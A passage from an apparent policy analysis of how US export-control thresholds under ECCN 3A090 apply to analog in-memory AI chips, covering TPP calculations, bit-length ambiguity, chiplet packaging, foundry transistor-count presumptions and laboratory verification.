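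BIS controls cards and computers through other entries, such as 4A090, which generally depend on whether the product contains a controlled chip. Under a note in the February 2025 text, a chip that is outside 3A090 because of the data center exclusion doesn't bring the product that contains it under those entries. An EN100 card is therefore outside them for the same reason as its chips.

The result would be different if EnCharge put four EN100 dies in one package. BIS appears to treat a package as one integrated circuit, so the package would have a TPP of 8000 and fall under 3A090.a even if EnCharge sold it only for workstations. The package would do the same work as today's card, perhaps a little more efficiently.

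This matters more for Mythic, which plans to combine chiplets. The company says a customer can stack 1024 or more of them into a machine that runs large language models. Mythic's *Manufacturing & Supply Chain* lists 3D hybrid bonding, which joins dies directly to one another, as part of the Vanguard platform. The chiplets' classification will depend largely on how many end up in one package.

Suppose that each chiplet really reaches 84 TOPS. The number of chiplets in a package that would bring it to each threshold is:

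| Threshold | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 3 | 5 |
| 4800 | 8 | 15 |

The lower threshold, a TPP of 1600, matters most for Vanguard. Its analog die uses a planar process, so only the area of the 5-nanometer digital die counts toward performance density, and a package that reaches the threshold would probably be dense enough for 3A090.a. Mythic markets Vanguard to data centers, so it can't rely on the data center exclusion. A package of three or four chiplets would then be in 3A090.a at 8 bits and outside 3A090 at 4 bits.

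The comparison with EnCharge suggests the real speed could be a sixth of the estimate, in which case a package would need about 15 chiplets to reach a TPP of 1600 at 8 bits. Mythic's *Changing the world, not the planet* includes a slide about scaling up to 120 TOPS for enterprise language models, which may be a slip for 120 TOPS per watt. If 120 TOPS is correct, the TPP at 8 bits is 960, which is outside 3A090.

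Mythic could also package every chiplet separately. Each would have a TPP of at most 672, and none would be in 3A090. Together, 1024 of them would have a TPP of about 688,000, or 143 times the main threshold. BIS added performance density to prevent this kind of substitution, but it matters only for chips with a TPP of 1600 or more. The November 2026 limit on data centers wouldn't cover the chiplets either, because it applies to chips in 3A090 and related entries.

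With conventional processors, splitting the work over a thousand small chips slows it down a lot, because they have to exchange so much data. Mythic claims that its chips don't need the fast links that graphics processors use, but it has an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody can test the claim until the product is out. Memory is also limited. If each chiplet has one analog die and each cell holds one weight, 1024 chiplets hold about 31 billion weights. A trillion-weight model, which Mythic says its technology can run, would take more than 33,000 chiplets. At the estimated speed, their combined TPP would be about 22 million, nearly twice the data center limit, but none of the chiplets would count toward that limit.

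### How fast a chip would have to be

If a data center chip's analog arrays are counted, the choice between 8 and 4 bits can affect its classification at any speed from 200 to just under 1200 TOPS. The table uses the February 2025 thresholds and assumes the same speed at either bit length.

| Speed | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 TOPS | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |
| 200 to under 400 | Depends on performance density | Outside 3A090 |
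| 400 to under 600 | Depends on performance density | Depends on performance density |
| 600 to under 1200 | 3A090.a | Depends on performance density |
| 1200 or more | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Between 400 and 600 TOPS, the choice of bit length matters because halving it also halves the performance density. At 8 bits, a 500 TOPS chip with 600 square millimeters of counted area has a TPP of 4000 and a density of 6.7, which puts it in 3A090.a. At 4 bits, the same chip has a TPP of 2000 and a density of 3.3, which puts it in 3A090.b.

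A data center chip with between 600 and 1200 TOPS is certain to be in 3A090.a at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it might be in 3A090.b, or in neither paragraph if its maker used a planar process.

The choice of bit length matters even more for a chip that isn't for data centers, because such a chip is excluded only if its total processing performance is below 4800. Mythic and Honda have announced that they are developing an analog chip for cars. If such a chip ran at 800 TOPS, its total processing performance would be 6400 at 8 bits, which puts it in 3A090.a, but only 3200 at 4 bits, which leaves it entirely outside 3A090.

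No analog chip from these companies with a published speed is between 600 and 1200 TOPS. The EN100 comes closest, at about 250 TOPS. IBM's and Mythic's existing designs are much slower, and would stay below 600 TOPS even on the largest die that ordinary lithography allows, about 858 square millimeters. IBM Research gives the 64-array chip's throughput as 400 billion operations per second per square millimeter, so a die that size would reach 343 TOPS. Its TPP would be about 2750 at 8 bits, which would put a data center version in 3A090.b, and about 1370 at 4 bits, which is below every threshold. Mythic's 40-nanometer flash design would reach only about 156 TOPS on the same size die, even if the 192-square-millimeter chip from the 2022 trade report ran at the M1108's full 35 TOPS.

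EnCharge is much closer to the threshold. Three EN100 dies in one package would reach about 750 TOPS, and their processor cores would draw only about 19 watts at the company's claimed efficiency. Eight Mythic chiplets would reach about 670 TOPS if the estimate of their speed is right.

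## How a chip's classification is made and checked

The company that exports a chip classifies it by working out the TPP, comparing the result with the thresholds in 3A090 and deciding whether the export needs a license. BIS doesn't have to confirm any of this beforehand, so an analog chip maker usually chooses between 4 and 8 bits on its own. Other companies check the result only in certain cases, such as when a contract manufacturer ships a chip made on an advanced process, or when a chip goes to China under a licensing policy from January 2026.

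### From a datasheet to a classification

The hypothetical 500-array chip runs at 655 TOPS with 8-bit inputs. If its maker includes the arrays in the calculation, the TPP is 5243 and the chip falls under 3A090.a.

The speed is the easiest part of this calculation for an outsider to check. In the February 2025 text, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumes that the speed is the highest the manufacturer claims, so an official or a competitor can look it up in a brochure. The assumption also discourages exaggeration. If the maker advertised 700 TOPS, the chip would have a TPP of 5600, and BIS doesn't say whether the maker could correct its own claim with a measurement. Advertising a lower speed doesn't reduce the TPP in the same way, because the theoretical maximum still applies.

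BIS makes no such assumption about bit length. For an analog chip, the maker has to justify that number from its own records.

### Asking BIS for a ruling

An exporter who isn't sure how to classify a chip may ask the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the bureau's *Assistance available from BIS for determining licensing and other requirements*. The exporter can request a commodity classification, which identifies the entry that covers a particular item, or an advisory opinion, which explains how BIS interprets the regulations. No other US agency can decide which entry applies, as BIS noted in the Federal Register (2010). BIS's *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions* sets a deadline of 14 days for classifications and 30 days for advisory opinions.

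The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the applicant to recommend a classification and explain it using the technical parameters in the entry. An applicant who can't recommend one must describe the ambiguities that prevented it. An analog chip maker would have at least two to describe: whether its arrays are digital processing units, and whether a conductance has a bit length. An advisory opinion might suit these questions better than a classification, because the answer could also apply to the company's next chip.

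It is unclear whether BIS has ever ruled on an analog chip. BIS sends a classification to the company that requested it, and the company has little reason to publicize a document that may reveal how it programs its cells. Some advisory opinions are public, but the best-known ones in this field concern cloud computing. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the export regulations. The November 2026 rule narrowed that position considerably. A favorable opinion on analog arrays could lose its value in the same way if BIS rewrote 3A090.

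### The presumption for contract manufacturers

Most chip designers send their designs to a foundry, which makes the dies, and often use a separate company to package and test them. In January 2025 BIS stopped letting foundries and packaging companies rely on whatever performance figure the designer gave them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained that designers might misrepresent a chip's performance and that foundries would struggle to catch them. Contracts can forbid a foundry from studying the design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file. BIS therefore preferred metrics that foundries can verify: the manufacturing process, which they already know, and the number of transistors.

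Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip is in 3A090.a, and that it is for data centers, if the chip is made on a 16- or 14-nanometer process or a more advanced one, or has non-planar transistors. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- An approved or authorized designer attests to a TPP and performance density that keep the chip out of 3A090.a.
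- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and attests to the same limit.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory (stacks of fast memory next to the processor), the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text doesn't give a higher limit for 2028, which may be an oversight. Under another passage in the same note, manufacturers are to presume that a chip is in 3A090.a if its count is "below" 30 billion. "Below" is almost certainly a drafting error, since BIS's explanation of the rule has "exceeding" there, but it was still in the corrected text of February 2025.

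The presumption applies only to the foundry and the packaging company. When EnCharge exports a finished EN100, it classifies the chip itself and can still use the exclusion for chips not meant for data centers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including IBM, Texas Instruments and Analog Devices but not Mythic or EnCharge. IBM was also one of the 24 approved packaging companies, and the bureau's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* still listed IBM in mid-2025. IBM could therefore attest to the TPP of its own 14-nanometer phase-change chip.

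A startup that isn't on the list can be an authorized designer if it has its headquarters in Taiwan or certain other places, mostly US partners, and gives the foundry information to pass on to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Under BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), a designer keeps this status after December 31, 2026, only if it has applied for approval, and the status ends 180 days after it applies. BIS expects the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

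A foundry can rely on an approved designer's attestation, but the attestation doesn't establish which bit length is correct. BIS has vetted the designer but not the calculation. The designer of the 500-array chip could therefore leave the arrays out in good faith and attest to a TPP near zero, and the foundry would have no basis for disputing it.

### Counting the transistors in an analog array

BIS offers two ways to count transistors. The simpler one multiplies the die's area by the process's transistor density, the number of transistors that fit into a square millimeter. BIS concedes that the result may be far above the true count. In borderline cases, the manufacturer can instead use design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

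A 16-nanometer process fits very roughly 30 million logic transistors into a square millimeter. At that density, the largest ordinary die, at 858 square millimeters, has fewer than 26 billion transistors, which is below the limit of 30 billion. A foundry could therefore clear any single-die analog chip on this process, however high its TPP. But SRAM packs transistors more tightly than logic does, and BIS doesn't say which density to use. At 80 million transistors per square millimeter, a die reaches the limit at 375 square millimeters, and a foundry with a larger SRAM-based chip would have to count the transistors from the layout.

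The simple method overstates the count most for resistive and phase-change arrays, whose memory devices aren't transistors. Judging by its claimed speed per unit of area, IBM's 64-array chip covers about 160 square millimeters. The simple method therefore gives an estimate of 4.8 billion transistors. Even with ten transistors in each of the chip's 4.2 million cells, the arrays would contain only 42 million. The overstatement doesn't matter here, because both figures are far below the limit.

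A more serious problem is that a chip with a low transistor count can still have a high TPP. BIS reasoned that a chip below the transistor limit is "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but this may not hold for analog hardware. A package of four EN100 dies would have a TPP of about 8000. If each die covered 100 square millimeters, the package would count as having only 12 billion transistors, so the attestation would overcome the presumption even though the package would still be in 3A090.a.

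Packages that combine old and new processes show the same mismatch. BIS counts transistors only on dies that fall under the presumption, so a planar 28-nanometer analog die adds nothing to the total. Suppose such a die supplies a TPP of 2000 and shares a package with a 5-nanometer digital die of 50 square millimeters. At 150 million transistors per square millimeter, the package's count is 7.5 billion transistors. A data center version would fall under 3A090.a because of its high performance density, but its transistor count is far below the limit.

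The presumption applies only to logic chips, so the maker of an analog chip might want to call its die a memory die to avoid the presumption, but a logic die when it calculates performance density. BIS could reasonably require the company to classify the die the same way for both purposes.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked BIS for several changes that would help small analog companies and laboratories:

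- an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors
- an exemption for shared wafers, on which several customers have prototypes made in batches of a few hundred dies
- permission to leave out "dummy" transistors, which do nothing but make the layout more uniform

It also pointed out that a packaging company has to attest to the final chip before it has received the die from the foundry. BIS mentions none of these requests in its summary of the November 2026 rule.

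### The November 2026 changes

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where advanced chips need a license. Morrison Foerster says the location of the designer's ultimate parent company also matters.

The most detailed account is a Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). It reports that both transistor-count routes are now closed if the designer or its ultimate parent is in one of the listed country groups, which include China and Russia, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Only the designer's own attestation remains. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia to order chips just under the transistor limit.

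For an analog chip on a 14-nanometer process, the routes now look like this:

| Designer, with no foreign parent | Attestation of TPP | Transistor count |
|---|---|---|
| US startup | If approved or authorized | Available |
| Singapore startup | Only if approved | Closed |
| Chinese company | Closed | Closed |

The middle row is the harshest for analog hardware. Suppose a Singapore startup designs an analog hearing-aid chip with a TPP of 20. Unless BIS approves the startup, the foundry must treat the chip as a data center chip in 3A090.a. The foundry can't accept the startup's TPP, so it doesn't matter whether the right bit length is 4 or 8.

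The change took effect quickly. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped filling affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below unless the customer has a US license. TSMC could previously check the computing power of some Chinese designs itself. The affected customers can generally still order 28- and 40-nanometer chips that use neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging.

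Analog designers depend less on advanced processes than digital designers do, since flash arrays such as Mythic's use 28- and 40-nanometer processes. The presumption doesn't apply to these chips. 3A090 still applies if their TPP is high enough, but the foundry then has to judge the TPP without a presumption.

### Laboratory tests for exports to China

One part of the export rules does require an independent check of TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 bound for China and Macau, with this check as a condition.

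Before each shipment leaves the United States, a third-party laboratory must certify that the chips' TPP and memory bandwidth, among other figures, are no higher than those in the license application. The laboratory tests a representative sample that it picks from the batch. It must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in the exporter or the buyer. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

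BIS requires the laboratory to have the expertise to confirm TPP but prescribes no test method. This may not matter much for a graphics processor, because the bit lengths are part of the design and the laboratory can time a large matrix multiplication. None of the analog chips with published speeds is likely to need such a test soon. If EnCharge wanted to sell a four-die EN100 package in China under this policy, the laboratory would have to test it, and would first have to decide what to measure.

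The same policy caps exports to China at half of what the maker has sold in the United States, measured in total TPP. The bit length doesn't affect this limit because it changes both totals by the same factor.

### What a laboratory could measure on an analog chip

Speed is the simplest property to measure. The laboratory loads a set of weights, sends in a long series of input vectors and counts the outputs per second. It can then calculate the MAC rate from that count and the numbers of rows and columns, as long as BIS has decided whether to count finished MACs or the smaller steps that make them up.

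The laboratory has to certify that the TPP is at or below the stated figure. A speed test can show that a chip reaches 250 TOPS, but it doesn't rule out a higher speed. On a digital chip, the laboratory could find the limit by raising the clock speed until the answers became wrong. An analog array has no such sharp limit, so the laboratory would need to know how much error to allow, and no standard sets that amount.

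The laboratory can also check the width of the inputs without seeing the circuit diagram. It sends every code from 0 to 255 to one row and looks at the outputs. If the chip drops the lowest two bits, the outputs come in groups of four identical values. Noise can hide the differences between outputs, so the laboratory averages many readings of each code. If raising the input by one code changes the output by a quarter of an ADC step, and a single reading has one full step of random noise, averaging 800 readings per code makes the difference five times as large as the remaining noise. All 256 codes then take 204,800 readings, or about 27 milliseconds at the speed of IBM's 64-array chip. This test needs no new standard, but it works only if the chip accepts digital inputs.

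Weight levels are harder to check. The laboratory would need the maker's programming software, and it could find only the levels the software allows.

The laboratory could measure output error by repeating IBM's test with random weights, but BIS would first have to prescribe the test conditions. BIS would also have to choose between the average chip in the sample and the best one, because analog chips of the same model, unlike digital ones, don't give identical answers.

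The last option is to run a reference network and measure its accuracy. This comes closest to what a customer cares about, but the result depends heavily on whether the maker has retrained the network to tolerate noise. A standard would have to specify the network, the test data and how much retraining the maker may do. A digital chip gets its TPP without any such test, so analog makers could fairly ask why their chips need one.

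### Comparing the three bit-length rules

BIS could assign analog chips a fixed 8 bits, as it did in October 2022. It could instead use the nominal bit length of the inputs and weights, which fits the rule's text since October 2023, or use effective bits.

| | Fixed 8 | Nominal | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider verify it? | Yes, once it is clear that the unit is analog | Yes for digital inputs, less easily for weights | Only with an agreed test |
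| Can a new label change it? | Yes, by calling the unit digital | Sometimes, for weights and unclocked pulses | No, but new test conditions can |
| Does it track useful performance? | Only near 8 bits | Roughly | Not reliably |

A fixed bit length leaves only speed to measure, which would suit a foundry or a customs officer. But it gives makers a reason to dispute whether their chips count as analog. A maker with 4-bit inputs would halve its chip's TPP if its arrays were treated as digital, and it would have a good argument for that if they used capacitors.

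How operations are counted also matters more under Fixed 8. On a bit-serial chip with 8-bit inputs and weights, counting one-bit steps instead of finished MACs would multiply the TPP by 64 under Fixed 8, compared with by 8 under the nominal rule.

The nominal rule is easiest to verify at the inputs, where a digital code enters the array through a DAC. A foundry can see the DAC's width in the layout, and a laboratory can test it from outside. Neither can tell how many levels a maker will program into a flash cell. The rule is therefore weakest when the weights have more bits than the inputs, as they might on a chip with 4-bit inputs and TetraMem's 2048-level cells. The maker could describe those cells as having 16 levels and cut the TPP by almost two thirds.

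Effective bits are the measure least suited to a system in which exporters classify their own chips, because exporters would choose the test conditions unless BIS prescribed them. BIS was also trying to avoid this kind of figure in January 2025, when it chose the process and the transistor count because manufacturers could verify them.

The simulations by Karfakis and Gupta partly test how well each rule tracks performance. Using fewer bits in the ADCs alone reduced the networks' accuracy only slightly. This change would leave the nominal and fixed ratings the same, but a rating based on the ADC's effective bits would fall by up to half. Using fewer bits in the input DACs as well reduced accuracy much more. The nominal rating would then fall if the weights also had fewer bits, while the fixed rating still wouldn't change. The nominal rule at least responds to the change that reduces accuracy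 most, although the simulations cover only a few networks. Its response is also crude, because cutting the bit length from 8 to 4 halves a chip's TPP whether the customer's network loses one point of accuracy or fifteen.
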